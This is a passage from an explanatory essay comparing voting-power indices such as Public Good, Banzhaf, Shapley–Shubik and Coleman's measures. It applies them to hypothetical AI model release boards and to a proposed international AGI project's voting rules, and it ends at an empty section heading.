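Checking for a veto or a dictator doesn't require the whole list. Aziz notes that a member has a veto if everyone else together would lose, and is a dictator if it also wins alone. As the axioms require, the calculated scores should sum to 1, interchangeable members should score the same, and powerless members should score 0.

The first of these checks catches errors in the division or the copying but not in the list, because dividing any set of counts by their total gives scores that sum to 1, even if the counts are wrong.

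The Python code in Numbers and Shapes' blog post *Voting power (5)* shows how this can happen. Its example is a committee with 10, 9, 6 and 5 votes and a threshold of 16. The code correctly finds three minimal winning coalitions, {10, 9}, {10, 6} and {9, 6, 5}, which give the smallest member a score of 1/7. But if the same votes are entered in ascending order, the code finds five coalitions, because it skips some items in a list by deleting others while looping through it. The smallest member's score rises to 3/13. The scores still sum to 1, and the number of memberships still equals the sum of the coalitions' sizes. The error is visible because the five coalitions include both {6, 10} and {5, 6, 10}, and no minimal winning coalition can contain another.

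The code also identifies members by their number of votes, so it cannot distinguish between members with the same number. The post recommends adding small fractions to the vote counts to tell them apart. On a board with one vote per member, using names is safer.

A result from Haradau and Napel can help find missing coalitions. A member's count equals the drop in the number of minimal winning coalitions when that member leaves and the threshold stays the same. The five-seat board has ten minimal winning coalitions under a plain majority. Removing the regulator leaves four, so the regulator's count must be six. The check works best if the program generates the smaller board's list from scratch.

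A surprising score can be correct. On the board with 4, 3, 1, 1 and 1 votes, the member with three votes scores 2/15, while each member with one vote scores 3/15. If the members are numbered in order, the minimal winning coalitions are {1, 2}, {1, 3, 4}, {1, 3, 5}, {1, 4, 5} and {2, 3, 4, 5}. A count by hand confirms that the second member is in only two of them.

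## Choosing between the Public Good index and its rivals

On the board with 4, 3, 1, 1 and 1 votes, the Public Good index, correctly calculated, gives the member with three votes a lower score than a member with one vote. Scholars have argued for decades over whether such a score can sensibly measure power, and the answer depends on which coalitions ought to count.

### Three rival indices

The Banzhaf index covers every way the members could vote, not only the minimal winning coalitions. It starts from an absolute measure for each member *i*:

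*β′*(*i*) = (1 / 2^(*n*−1)) × Σ [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)], with the sum running over all groups *S* of the other members.

The bracket equals 1 if *i*'s vote turns a losing group into a winning one, and 0 otherwise. If every member votes yes or no independently and with even odds, *β′*(*i*) is the probability that *i* is critical. Dividing *β′*(*i*) by the sum of *β′* over all members gives the Banzhaf index. Lionel Penrose proposed the measure in 1946, and the lawyer John Banzhaf reinvented it in the 1960s (Felsenthal and Machover, 2004, *Voting Power Measurement*). Penrose knew that representatives do not vote at random, but he defended the assumption, arguing that their future decisions are hard to predict.

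The Shapley–Shubik index imagines the members joining in a random order and credits the one whose vote completes a majority:

*φ*(*i*) = Σ [*s*!(*n* − *s* − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)], where *s* is the number of members in *S*.

*Dimensions of Power* (Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026), a guide to using power indices to explain the outputs of AI systems, compares the Banzhaf and Shapley weightings. Banzhaf's formula gives every coalition the same weight, while Shapley's weights each coalition by the number of orderings that produce it.

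The Shapley-Shubik index can be derived without assuming that committee members queue up to vote, which few people believe they do. Felsenthal and Machover credit this other derivation to Straffin and describe it as treating voters like identical clones. It assumes that all members share one unknown probability of voting yes, and that every value of it is equally likely. On the five-seat board, a member's chance of being critical is 6/16 under independent voting but only 1/5 under Straffin's assumption, because the other four split evenly less often if they lean the same way. Members of a release board who all read the same test results may well lean the same way.

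The Deegan–Packel index uses only the minimal winning coalitions. It assumes that they are all equally likely and that the members of each divide a fixed prize equally:

*ρ*(*i*) = (1 / |*M*|) × Σ 1/|*S*|, with the sum running over the minimal winning coalitions *S* that contain *i*.

Here |*M*| is the number of minimal winning coalitions and |*S*| is the number of members in *S*. The Public Good index uses the same coalitions but gives each member full credit for every one they belong to.

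### A board with twenty equal votes

Suppose a release board has 20 members with one vote each, and approval takes 11 votes. Five parties appoint the members. Industry appoints seven, the national government appoints four, and an allied government, a body of evaluators and a public-interest group appoint three each. If the members always vote as their appointers wish, the board is a game between five parties with 7, 4, 3, 3 and 3 votes.

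This game has the same five minimal winning coalitions as the board with 4, 3, 1, 1 and 1 votes: industry with the national government, industry with any two of the three-seat parties, and all four parties other than industry.

| Index | Seven seats | Four seats | Each party with three seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public Good | 4/15 (26.7%) | 2/15 (13.3%) | 3/15 (20%) |
| Deegan–Packel | 30% | 15% | 18.3% |
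| Banzhaf | 44% | 20% | 12% |
| Shapley–Shubik | 45% | 20% | 11.7% |

Both indices that use only minimal coalitions give the national government a lower score than a party with three seats. They therefore violate local monotonicity, the requirement that a member with more votes never scores lower than one with fewer. The Banzhaf and Shapley–Shubik indices always satisfy this requirement.

The three-seat parties score higher because they need more partners. Industry and the four-seat party have a majority by themselves, so that party appears in only one minimal coalition with industry. A three-seat party needs a second partner and can choose between two, so it appears in two of these coalitions. Yet four seats would complete a majority whenever three would.

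### The case for counting only minimal coalitions

Holler's reason for leaving out the other coalitions comes from the political theorist Brian Barry, who wrote that "public policy is a public good (or bad)". Barry's example was the death penalty, which pleases or displeases people according to their views, however they voted. Nobody can divide such an outcome among the winners, so it makes sense to give each member of a winning coalition full credit for it.

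Surplus members of a coalition, whose votes it does not need, get the outcome they want without contributing to it, so Holler regards them as potential free riders. He accepts that coalitions with surplus members often form, but in *Pathology or Revelation?* he attributes this to "luck or ideology" and concludes that such coalitions should not count in a measure of power.

A release decision fits the first part of this argument well. If a released model helps someone attack a hospital's computers, the harm can reach people whose representatives voted against the release, and one person's exposure does not reduce anyone else's. Felsenthal and Machover also think that many, perhaps most, collective decisions produce a public good or bad that affects outsiders as well as voters.

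The profits from releasing the model are a private good, and the developer takes much of them. But the winning coalition does not divide them, because the developer earns the same revenue whichever three members approve the model, and the public-interest member gets no share for voting yes. The profits do give the developer a strong motive to vote yes, but an a priori index leaves out all members' motives. The winning coalition would have a private good to divide if the developer offered something in return for votes, such as early access to the model.

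The argument about surplus members fits the board less well. Six of the sixteen ways to approve a model on the five-seat board have four or five yes votes. An evaluator who believes a model is safe has no reason to vote no just because three colleagues have already voted yes. Fear of blame could give members such a reason, since each might prefer to let three others take responsibility for a risky release. But they might equally want as many colleagues as possible to share the blame.

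### Influence and prizes

In *Notions of A Priori Voting Power*, Machover rejects the Public Good index because he finds its reasoning untenable and its scores intuitively wrong. He considers the combination decisive, because people would have to accept that their intuition was faulty if the reasoning were convincing, and could look for better reasoning if the scores were acceptable.

His objection depends on a distinction between two kinds of power. "I-power" is influence over whether a proposal passes. "P-power" is a voter's expected share of a prize that the winners take.

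Members can have influence without bargaining. Each member votes for what they think best, and a coalition is the set of members who happen to vote the same way, so this notion of influence applies even with a secret ballot. A member's gain or loss from a proposal may affect their vote, but it is not part of the voting rule.

Influence also has an absolute size, which the Public Good index does not measure. Machover compares two committees of seven, one that needs unanimity and one that needs four votes. Each member has a seventh of the total power in both, but the probability that a member is critical is 1/64 in the first, where all six others must vote yes, and 20/64 in the second. Similarly, raising the five-seat board's threshold from three to five would reduce each member's chance of being critical from 6/16 to 1/16, but each member's Public Good index would stay at 20 per cent.

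Dividing a prize requires members to see who voted for the winning side and to bargain beforehand over their shares. A member whose vote isn't needed to win would take a share without adding anything, so the others have a reason to leave that member out. This makes the Deegan–Packel index's focus on minimal coalitions at least superficially plausible.

Machover argues that the Public Good index mixes the two ideas inconsistently. Its supporting argument assumes that the outcome is a public good, which members can enjoy without rivalry, and that forming a coalition costs nothing, but also that only members of a minimal winning coalition may enjoy the good. Machover objects that if sharing costs nothing, members have nothing to bargain over, free-riding has no meaning, and keeping surplus members out would be "wanton gratuitous vindictiveness".

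Machover does not think luck can explain the surplus members either. If votes follow a binding bargain, a member who is promised nothing has no reason to vote yes, so an oversized coalition cannot form by chance. If members vote on the merits, oversized coalitions form all the time, and there is no reason to ignore them. It is also unclear who would be entitled to the good. If industry, the national government and two three-seat parties all vote yes on the 20-seat board, their coalition contains two minimal ones, industry with the national government and industry with the two three-seat parties.

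One could repair the argument by assuming that coalitions take effort to form, which would give members a reason to avoid surplus partners. But Machover points out that treating all minimal coalitions as equally likely would then be much harder to justify. On the 20-seat board, for example, one minimal coalition requires two parties to agree and another requires four.

### How well the replies work

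Holler answers that his index measures influence and that Machover has misclassified it. He notes that Felsenthal and Machover describe Luther Martin's early approach as a measure of influence and say it is the closest to Holler's index. Felsenthal later tested the index against six requirements for a measure of prize shares, and it failed four. Holler agrees that the index should not be classed as a measure of prize shares, because it was never intended as one.

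He also accepts that people outside the coalition may enjoy the public good, but says they are lucky and have no influence on whether anyone produces it. He justifies counting minimal coalitions with an idea from the philosophy of causation, that a cause is a necessary element of a sufficient set. A minimal winning coalition is such a set because its yes votes together suffice for approval and each one is necessary.

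These replies remove the contradiction, because nobody has to stop surplus members from enjoying the good. But they also drop the bargaining that was supposed to single out minimal coalitions, which leaves the argument about causation as the only justification for the index.

The Public Good index only partly captures influence in the ordinary sense. Suppose industry, the national government and the evaluators approve a model with 14 votes. The national government could have stopped the release by voting no, but the evaluators could not. The national government therefore had influence over this vote and the evaluators had none, yet the index gives the national government no credit for it. Holler could answer that industry and the national government were enough to approve the model and the index already counts them as a pair, so counting them again with an unnecessary third party would count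 the same cause twice.

This defence is reasonable if the index is meant to count the distinct ways to assemble an approval. If it is meant to measure how often a member can change the result, Machover is right that the oversized coalitions should be counted. Even the philosophers Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees, who used the same idea of causation to assign shares of responsibility, chose a weaker version of it that leads to the Banzhaf index.

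### What a violation of local monotonicity means

Felsenthal and Machover argued in 1998 that an index which breaks this requirement is "pathological" and that nobody should use it to measure a priori power. Holler replies that nobody would need a power index if votes were a good guide to power, and that a large party can be a less welcome partner than a small one. In his example, four parties have 45, 20, 20 and 15 votes, and 51 are needed to win. The two parties with 20 votes are each critical if the party with 15 joins them, but neither is if the party with 45 joins. If they want to be critical, they will prefer the smaller partner. This is plausible for parties negotiating to form a government, but has little to do with a board whose members vote on whether a model is safe.

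Holler also argues that every established index can give a member less power after its share of the votes rises. Machover calls this a red herring, and he is probably right. When one member's share rises, other members' shares change too, whereas local monotonicity compares two members under the same rule.

*How to sell power indices*, an unfinished draft by Holler (2002), offers a better argument. Local monotonicity can fail whenever an index treats some coalitions as more probable than others, including when an analyst estimates the probabilities from past votes. If the national government and industry hardly ever agreed, the government might have less influence than a three-seat party. But an analyst would need to know something about the members to conclude this, and the Public Good index gives the government a low score without using any such information.

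Holler and Napel proposed that a violation is a useful warning. As Holler reports their argument, a violation indicates either that a group and everyone outside it can both fail to win, which allows deadlock, or that two opposing groups can both win. The 20-seat board can deadlock at ten votes to ten, for example if industry and one three-seat party oppose the other three parties. Adding a twenty-first seat would make ties impossible while keeping the threshold at 11. No party would then score lower than a smaller one, whichever party got the seat.

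The second kind of warning explains why a developer with a veto came last when the analyst scored blocking coalitions. The developer could block alone, but three other members could block without it.

But the warning is unreliable on larger boards. Freixas and Kurz (2014), in *The cost of getting local monotonicity*, give a family of counterexamples, the smallest of which has six parties. They hold 4, 3, 3, 1, 1 and 1 of the 13 seats, and a decision takes seven votes. Ties are impossible, and two opposing groups cannot both win. Yet the largest party belongs to three minimal winning coalitions and scores 3/17, while each party with three seats belongs to four and scores 4/17.

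For boards with weighted votes and at most five parties, their calculations support Holler and Napel's interpretation, since every violation comes with possible deadlock or with two opposing groups that can both win. But deadlock can also occur without a violation. The five-seat board with a threshold of four can deadlock at three votes to two, yet everyone scores 20 per cent. It is easier to look for possible deadlocks directly than to infer them from a power index.

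Kurz takes a position between the two sides. He does not think that violations of local monotonicity should disqualify the index, and he partly agrees that they may detect unusual games, but he has not seen a convincing explanation of what they detect. Coalition sizes provide part of an explanation. Freixas and Kurz prove that the Public Good index satisfies local monotonicity in any weighted game whose minimal winning coalitions are all the same size. The index therefore satisfies it on the five-seat board, with or without the regulator's veto, because all that board's minimal winning coalitions have three members. The result does not apply to the 20-seat board, whose minimal winning coalitions contain two, three or four parties.

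### What the oversized coalitions add

Widgrén (2002), in *On the Probabilistic Relationship between the Public Good Index and the Normalized Banzhaf Index*, separates the part of the Banzhaf index that comes from minimal coalitions from the rest. If *β*(*i*) is a member's Banzhaf index and *h*(*i*) its Public Good index, then

*β*(*i*) = (1 − *π*) × *h*(*i*) + *π* × *ε*(*i*).

To find *π*, the analyst counts every case in which a member is critical and takes the fraction that occur in oversized coalitions. The last term, *ε*(*i*), is member *i*'s share of the cases in oversized coalitions.

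The parties on the 20-seat board are critical in 25 cases, 15 in minimal coalitions and 10 in oversized ones, so *π* is 10/25 = 0.4. Industry accounts for seven of the ten oversized cases, the national government for three and the smaller parties for none. The national government's Banzhaf index is therefore 0.6 × 2/15 + 0.4 × 3/10 = 0.20, and each three-seat party's is 0.6 × 3/15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.12.

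The national government's three cases are the coalitions in which it joins industry and one smaller party, and they put it ahead of the three-seat parties. Widgrén attributes this part of the Banzhaf index to a special type of luck, but "luck" seems a strange name for a position from which the government could have stopped the release.

Freixas and Kurz looked for a compromise by mixing the Banzhaf and Public Good indices. They give weight *α* to a member's Banzhaf count (the number of coalitions in which it is critical) and weight 1 − *α* to its number of minimal winning coalitions. Each minimal winning coalition therefore adds 1 to a member's score, and each non-minimal coalition in which it is critical adds *α*. On the 20-seat board, the national government scores 2 + 3*α* and each three-seat party scores 3, so the government scores at least as high as those parties only if *α* is at least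 one third.

Other boards need a larger *α*. To guarantee local monotonicity on every weighted board with *n* ≥ 3 members, *α* must be at least (*n* − 3)/(*n* − 1). Freixas and Kurz found by computer that this bound is exact for up to ten members. The bound is one half for five members and seven ninths for ten. It approaches 1 as boards grow, so the only mixture that works for boards of every size is the Banzhaf count itself.

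They recommend the mixtures for dividing a public good fairly, because the mixtures emphasise minimal coalitions more than the Banzhaf index does. These are less useful for a release board, because it is hard to think of a fact about its members that would justify giving an oversized coalition exactly half the weight of a minimal one.

### Which index for which question

Napel thinks most debates about which index is better are futile, and borrows a comparison with road maps and geological maps, which show different aspects of the same place. The choice still matters for a release board, because an analyst who uses the wrong index may report that the national government has less power than the evaluators.

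The Banzhaf measure should be the default for finding out how much a member can affect a decision. It crudely assumes that members vote independently and are equally likely to vote yes or no, but it allows for members voting on the merits and includes approvals with votes to spare. It is best to report the absolute probability along with the share, since only the probability shows how a higher threshold changes everybody's influence. The Banzhaf scores are also the same whether the analyst asks who can approve a model or who can block it, which avoids the Public Good index's problem with the developer's veto.

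If members are likely to be swayed by the same evidence, the Shapley–Shubik index, under Straffin's interpretation, is a useful second calculation. On the 20-seat board, it hardly changes the result.

The Shapley–Shubik and Deegan–Packel indices are also candidates when the winners divide something fixed, such as a limited number of early-access places reserved for members who vote yes. The scores would be rough estimates because, as Machover points out, nobody has a convincing general model of how more than two voters would bargain over such a prize. An ordinary release vote has no fixed prize to divide, so this reason for using either index does not apply.

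The Public Good index is suited to the narrower question of how many different coalitions can approve a release with no vote to spare, and how many of those include a particular member. This can matter if supporters of a release are trying to find just enough votes, or if an investigator wants to know which combinations of members could have been responsible for it. On a small board, the list of these coalitions is also short enough for members to check themselves.

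The index is less suitable for ranking members by influence, especially if the minimal coalitions differ in size. An analyst who uses it this way should also calculate the Banzhaf index. If the rankings differ, the next step is to list the oversized coalitions in which the lower-ranked member is critical and ask whether the members of each could plausibly vote together.

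## Testing whether one member holds decisive power

The Public Good Index can identify a dictator with certainty, because a dictator scores 1 and a member who is not a dictator can score at most 1/2. It is much less reliable at showing how close a member comes to deciding alone. On some boards, a member who needs almost no help to win a vote scores the same as its colleagues or lower.

### The ceiling at one half

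*The power of the largest player* proves that the ceiling holds on boards of any size. If a member cannot approve a model alone, every minimal winning coalition it belongs to contains at least one other member. Each of these coalitions adds one membership to that member's count and at least one to the combined count of the others, so the member's share of all memberships is at most half.

If the member can approve a model alone, its only minimal winning coalition is itself, because any larger group containing it would include unnecessary members. Its count is therefore 1. Unless it is a dictator, some group without it can also approve a model, so the other members' counts add up to at least 1 and its share is again at most half.

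A regulator with a veto reaches the ceiling of 1/2 if and only if it needs just one of its four colleagues to win. The four minimal winning coalitions are then all pairs, and the regulator has four of the eight memberships. If the board grows to 21 members and the regulator still needs only one ally, who can be any of its twenty colleagues, its Public Good Index stays at 1/2. Its Shapley–Shubik index rises from 4/5 to 20/21, and its Banzhaf index rises from 15/19 to more than 99.99 per cent.

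Kurz reports a theorem that covers six indices, including the Public Good and Deegan–Packel indices. On a large enough board, a member's value under each of the six is either exactly 1 or at most slightly more than 1/2. Under the Public Good index, it is either 1 or at most 1/2 on a board of any size. The Banzhaf and Shapley–Shubik indices have no such gap, and on suitable boards their values come arbitrarily close to any number between 1/2 and 1.

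Kurz asks whether real committees have a clear break between half power and full power, or a continuum. A continuum seems more realistic for a release board. A regulator that needs the support of any one of twenty colleagues will nearly always get it, while a regulator that needs the support of its only colleague may not, yet both score 1/2. *The power of the largest player* concludes that indices with this gap are unsuitable when distinguishing between large players' influence is essential, which is the purpose of this test.

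### How much a veto is worth

Suppose one member of an *n*-member board has a veto and needs any *k* of the other *n* − 1 members to agree. There are C(*n* − 1, *k*) ways to choose them, and each choice gives a minimal winning coalition of *k* + 1 members. The veto member is in all of these coalitions, so its score is

C(*n* − 1, *k*) / [(*k* + 1) × C(*n* − 1, *k*)] = 1/(*k* + 1).

The other members divide the remaining *k*/(*k* + 1) equally.

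On the five-seat board, the regulator's score falls from 1/2 to 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5 as the number of allies it needs to approve a model rises from one to four. The fall makes sense as a measure of its power to approve, because it depends on more members each time, but it can still block a model alone in all four cases. When it needs all four allies, every member has a veto and scores 1/5, which is also each member's score under a plain majority, where no one has a veto.

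The veto member's score does not depend on the size of the board. A veto member that needs two allies scores 1/3 on a board of three, where everyone must agree, and also on a board of 21. The other members each score 1/3 on the small board but only 1/30 on the large one, so it is better to report the ratio of the veto member's score to another member's, (*n* − 1)/*k*, than the veto member's score alone.

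The formula assumes that the other members are interchangeable. *The power of the largest player* gives an example where they are not. Four property owners hold 50, 26, 15 and 9 per cent of a community association and decide by a two-thirds majority. The largest owner has a veto and can pass a proposal either with the second owner or with the two smallest together. These two coalitions have five memberships in total, two of them held by the largest owner, so it scores 2/5 and the others 1/5 each. If the largest owner could win only with the second, it would score 1/2, so having another way to win lowers its score.

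Felsenthal and Machover proposed that a veto member's share should be at least 1 divided by the size of the smallest winning coalition. *The Blocker Postulates for Measures of Voting Power* (Abizadeh and Vetta, 2022) discusses this minimum. The Shapley–Shubik index always meets it, but the Banzhaf index can fall below it. The Public Good index gives a veto member exactly the minimum when the other board members are interchangeable. It gives the largest property owner only 2/5, which is below the minimum of 1/2 because the smallest winning coalition has two members.

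Abizadeh and Vetta don't accept this minimum as a test of voting power. They think it describes what a vote is worth to an outsider who wants to buy the cheapest set of votes that can pass a proposal. They suggest comparing the veto member with a dictator instead. The members of a winning coalition can act together as a dictator, so a veto member among them should have at least an equal share of a dictator's power. A dictator scores 1 on the Public Good index, so for this index the revised test sets the same minimum, and the index fails it in the same example.

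### Five rules compared

The next table gives every member's score on the five-seat board under five rules. Under the last rule, the developer recuses itself, the other four members vote, and a chair chosen from among them breaks ties. The chair can then approve a model with one ally, and the other three members can approve it without the chair.

| Rule | Member | Public Good | Banzhaf | Shapley–Shubik |
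|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any three of the five | Everyone | 1/5 (20%) | 1/5 (20%) | 1/5 (20%) |
| Regulator has a veto and needs two others | Regulator | 1/3 (33%) | 11/23 (48%) | 3/5 (60%) |
| | Each other member | 1/6 (17%) | 3/23 (13%) | 1/10 (10%) |
| The same, but the other four can override the veto together | Regulator | 3/11 (27%) | 5/13 (38%) | 2/5 (40%) |
| | Each other member | 2/11 (18%) | 2/13 (15%) | 3/20 (15%) |
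| Regulator and allied government both have vetoes and need one other | Each veto member | 1/3 (33%) | 7/17 (41%) | 9/20 (45%) |
| | Each other member | 1/9 (11%) | 1/17 (6%) | 1/30 (3%) |
| Four voters, chair breaks ties | Chair | 1/3 (33%) | 1/2 (50%) | 1/2 (50%) |
| | Each other member | 2/9 (22%) | 1/6 (17%) | 1/6 (17%) |

The single-veto board has 11 winning coalitions, and the regulator is critical in all of them. Each of the other four members is critical only when exactly one of the remaining three also joins the regulator. That gives three cases per member, or 23 in total with the regulator's 11. For the Shapley–Shubik index, the regulator completes a winning coalition whenever at least two colleagues come before it in the ordering, which happens in three of its five possible positions.

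The Public Good index gives the top score of 1/3 to a regulator with the only veto, to each of two members with vetoes, and to a chair with no veto, although their positions are very different. The regulator can block every release, and no other member can do so alone. When two members have vetoes, each can block a release the other wants. The chair's three colleagues can outvote it.

The other two indices separate these cases but rank them differently. The chair has the highest Banzhaf score in the table, while the regulator with the only veto has the highest Shapley–Shubik score. Part of the chair's lead arises because there are only four voters in that case, so an equal share would be 25 per cent. The regulator scores lower on all three indices when the other four members can override it, although they must all agree to do so. No cut-off in any column would reliably show whether a member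 is decisive.

The indices can differ much more on a large body. Petróczy (2026), in *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system*, considers one member with 20 per cent of the votes and 50 small members that split the rest equally, with a threshold of half. The large member's Banzhaf index is 47.7 per cent and its Shapley–Shubik index is 25.5 per cent. Its Public Good index is only about 2.6 per cent, close to the 1.9 per cent of each small member, because the large member needs 19 small ones to form a winning coalition and the index credits all 20 equally.

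With 300 small members, the Banzhaf index rises to 99.9 per cent while the Shapley–Shubik index stays at about 25 per cent. Petróczy uses the Banzhaf index for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which has a few large members and many small ones, because earlier research found that the Shapley–Shubik index tends to understate the largest member's actual influence in such bodies. An analyst of a large international release board should probably use the Banzhaf index too.

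### When more power lowers the score

A developer with a veto ranked last when the analyst scored members' power to block instead of their power to approve. The same happens to the single-veto regulator, whose score falls from 1/3 to 1/13 while each colleague's rises to 3/13.

Braham and van Hees (2009), in *Degrees of Causation*, found the same numbers when they tried to measure each voter's contribution to an outcome. In their example, a committee of five chooses an option if the first member or at least three of the others vote for it, and all five do. Counting minimal sets of votes that were enough for the result gives the first member 1/13 of the causal contribution and each of the others 3/13. Braham and van Hees call this "a questionable allocation", since the first member can do alone anything the others can do.

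They trace the problem to the requirement that every member of a set be necessary. If they instead count every sufficient set in which a given vote is critical, the first member gets 11/23 and the others get 3/23 each, which are the Banzhaf scores of the single-veto board.

Holler replies by asking instead who can bring about the opposite decision, as in his example of the polluted lake. The first member then has the highest score, which is much more convincing. Holler suggests that an odd ranking may mean the analyst has asked the wrong question, and that the index may work better as an indicator, like a warning light, than as a measure. He leaves open which signals it should give.

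This reply works only if the analyst already knows which ranking is odd. An analyst who knows that the first member can decide alone doesn't need the warning, but others may believe the score. Holler later added that Braham and van Hees's correction ignores how a member's power depends on other members' resources. This objection is hard to accept because whether a member is critical in a coalition always depends on the votes the others bring to it.

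Scoring only approval does not avoid the problem either. Suppose the five-seat board keeps the plain majority rule but adds an emergency clause that lets the regulator approve a model alone. The clause only adds to the regulator's power, but the regulator's minimal winning coalitions fall from six to one and its score drops from 1/5 to 1/13, while each colleague's rises to 3/13. If the charter also required the other four to be unanimous when they act without the regulator, all five members would score 1/5, as they do under a plain majority, even though the regulator's Banzhaf index would be 79 per cent.

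### Comparing members without an index

Kurz describes a comparison that avoids this reversal. One member is at least as strong as another if every winning coalition that includes the second but not the first would still win with the first in the second's place. On the board with the emergency clause, the regulator can replace any colleague in this way, but no colleague can replace the regulator when it approves a model alone. The regulator is therefore strictly stronger than every colleague.

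The comparison gives the same answer for approval and blocking, because when one member replaces another among the yes voters, the two also trade places among the no voters. It can't always rank every member. For example, if approval requires at least one of two governments and at least one of two outsiders, a government and an outsider can approve together, but two governments or two outsiders can't. Neither kind of member can always replace the other, so neither is stronger and no member dominates the board.

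This comparison also doesn't show how large a member's advantage is. Measuring that separately for approval and blocking takes two numbers. Coleman (1968), in *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act*, analysed the power to initiate action and the power to prevent it, and Leech (2002), in *The Use of Coleman's Power Indices*, gives the formulas:

- Power to prevent = the number of winning coalitions in which the member is critical, divided by the number of all winning coalitions.
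- Power to initiate = the same number of critical cases, divided by the number of losing coalitions.

If every split of votes is equally likely, the power to prevent is the chance that a member could have stopped a model the board approved. The power to initiate is the chance that the member's yes vote would have been enough to approve a model the board refused. Both are 100 per cent for a dictator. Leech stresses that a veto gives a member full power to prevent action without making it a dictator, because its power to initiate action may still be small.

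| Rule | Member | Power to prevent | Power to initiate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any three of the five | Everyone | 38% | 38% |
| Regulator has a veto | Regulator | 100% | 52% |
| | Each other member | 27% | 14% |
| Veto with an override | Regulator | 83% | 50% |
| | Each other member | 33% | 20% |
| Two vetoes | Each veto member | 100% | 28% |
| | Each other member | 14% | 4% |
| Four voters, chair breaks ties | Chair | 75% | 75% |
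| | Each other member | 25% | 25% |

The power to prevent and the power to initiate, measured separately, distinguish the three positions with a Public Good score of 1/3. Adding a second veto leaves the regulator's power to prevent at 100 per cent but cuts its power to initiate from 52 to 28 per cent. The founders might want this on a board meant to hold back dangerous models, but saying that the regulator has a third of the power in both cases would be misleading.

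Dividing either of Coleman's measures by its total across members gives the Banzhaf index, but it removes the difference between preventing and initiating, which an analyst needs here. Leech notes that many authors treat the two measures as redundant because both give the same index after this division. If exactly half of all possible vote splits lead to approval, as when three votes out of five are required, the two measures are equal and reporting both adds nothing.

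Another option is to score blocking by counting minimal blocking coalitions separately. *An Axiomated Family of Power Indices for Simple n-Person Games* presents a family of indices that does this, as a counterpart to a generalised Deegan–Packel index. But if all minimal blocking coalitions are equally likely and their members share the credit equally, every member of the single-veto board scores 1/5 for blocking. This is better than ranking the regulator last, but the scores still don't reflect the veto.

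### A proposal for an international AGI project

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, contains a voting rule detailed enough to test. It proposes that a group of mostly democratic countries jointly develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people. Forethought describes the note as work in progress and expects many of its details to be wrong.

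The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity, which determines votes. The eight other founders (the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) would hold 15 per cent between them. Another 10 per cent would go to countries in good standing. The remaining 23 per cent would be for sale to other countries and companies, though companies would get no votes.

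Most decisions would require a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. It is a dictator on these matters and scores 1 on all three indices. Forethought accepts this to make the project feasible and fast. Major decisions, including deployment and the release of model weights, would require two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of nine).

If only founders vote, the United States has 52 of 67 votes, or 78 per cent, so it meets the first requirement alone and the other founders cannot meet it without the United States. It still needs the votes of any five of the other eight founders. This is a single-veto board with *k* = 5, and the formula gives the United States an index of 1/6.

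| Measure | United States | Each other founder |
|---|---|---|
| Public Good | 1/6 (16.7%) | 5/48 (10.4%) |
| Banzhaf | 93/373 (24.9%) | 35/373 (9.4%) |
| Shapley–Shubik | 4/9 (44.4%) | 5/72 (6.9%) |
| Power to prevent | 100% | 38% |
| Power to initiate | 22% | 8% |

The founders' requirement therefore limits the United States considerably. It can block any deployment but would often be unable to get one approved. Its measured advantage over the other founders depends heavily on the index used. Its score is 1.6 times another founder's on the Public Good index and 6.4 times on the Shapley–Shubik index.

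Other countries' votes could not raise the United States' Public Good score above 1/6. The United States would still have a veto, and a member with a veto scores 1 divided by the average size of the minimal winning coalitions. Each of these coalitions would contain at least six founders, so their average size could not be less than six.

How the two-thirds is counted also matters. If it means two-thirds of all equity, including non-voting shares, approval takes 66.7 percentage points. When only founders vote, they have exactly 67 between them, so any founder with more than a third of a percentage point would have a veto. If every founder held more than that, deployment would need unanimity and each would score 1/9.

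The draft treaty in the note's appendix changes the result in the opposite direction. Deployment is still a major decision, but it requires only two-thirds of the vote share, without the founders' separate agreement. If only founders vote, the United States can approve or refuse a deployment alone, and its score rises from 1/6 to 1. If the countries in good standing also vote their 10 per cent, the United States has 52 of 77 votes, still just over two-thirds. An analyst who encoded only the main text would miss this change. The omission of the founders' separate agreement may be an oversight, since Forethought presents the treaty as a more detailed version of the same proposal.

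Forethought also proposes checks outside the vote. The project's data centres would have kill switches that leaders of every founding country could access. If each country could use a switch alone, any of the nine could stop a model after its deployment. Whether a model stays in use would then be a separate game in which every founder has a veto and scores 1/9.

The proposal draws on Intelsat, an international satellite organisation. According to Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), important decisions under Intelsat's interim rules needed the US votes plus another 12.5 per cent, which required some European support. After 60 days the additional share fell to 8.5 per cent, which the United States could reach without Europe. The United States had a veto throughout, but European members could jointly block a decision only during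 the first 60 days. A release board with a similar deadline would need separate lists of winning coalitions for the periods before and after it.

### A protocol for release boards

These cases suggest doing the simplest checks before calculating the index. Once the analyst has specified the decision and listed its winning coalitions, the test has five steps.

1. Look for vetoes and dictators by asking whether everyone else together would lose without a member and whether it can win alone. A dictator needs no score. A member that can win alone but has no veto can approve a model but cannot stop the others from approving one. Then look for powerless members.

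2. Compare the remaining members in pairs by checking whether each could replace the other in every winning coalition. If one member is strictly stronger than everybody else, name it before calculating its score, because the index may put it last.

3. Calculate the Public Good index for approval and report every member's count and score. A veto member's 1/3 means one thing if its colleagues have 1/3 each and another if they have 1/30.

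4. List the minimal blocking coalitions separately, without scoring them, and report each member's power to prevent approval. If the founders worry mainly about a dangerous release, they should also look at the power to initiate, since a member with a veto can stop a release but may be far from able to force one through.

5. Report the Banzhaf index as a second measure, or the Shapley–Shubik index if members are likely to respond to the same evidence in the same way. If the second index changes the order of the members or greatly widens the gap between them, show readers the coalitions that cause the difference. On the board with the emergency clause, these would be the groups in which the regulator already has one or two colleagues' votes and could have approved the model without them.

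## Seats that vote together or share an appointer

All these tests treat each seat as a separate player. If the developer on the five-seat board pays most of the evaluator's bills, the two may act as one player, leaving only four. The analyst therefore has to look for blocs, meaning seats that always vote together, before counting coalitions. The blocs on the 20-seat board were given, but a real charter rarely lists them.

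### Finding the blocs

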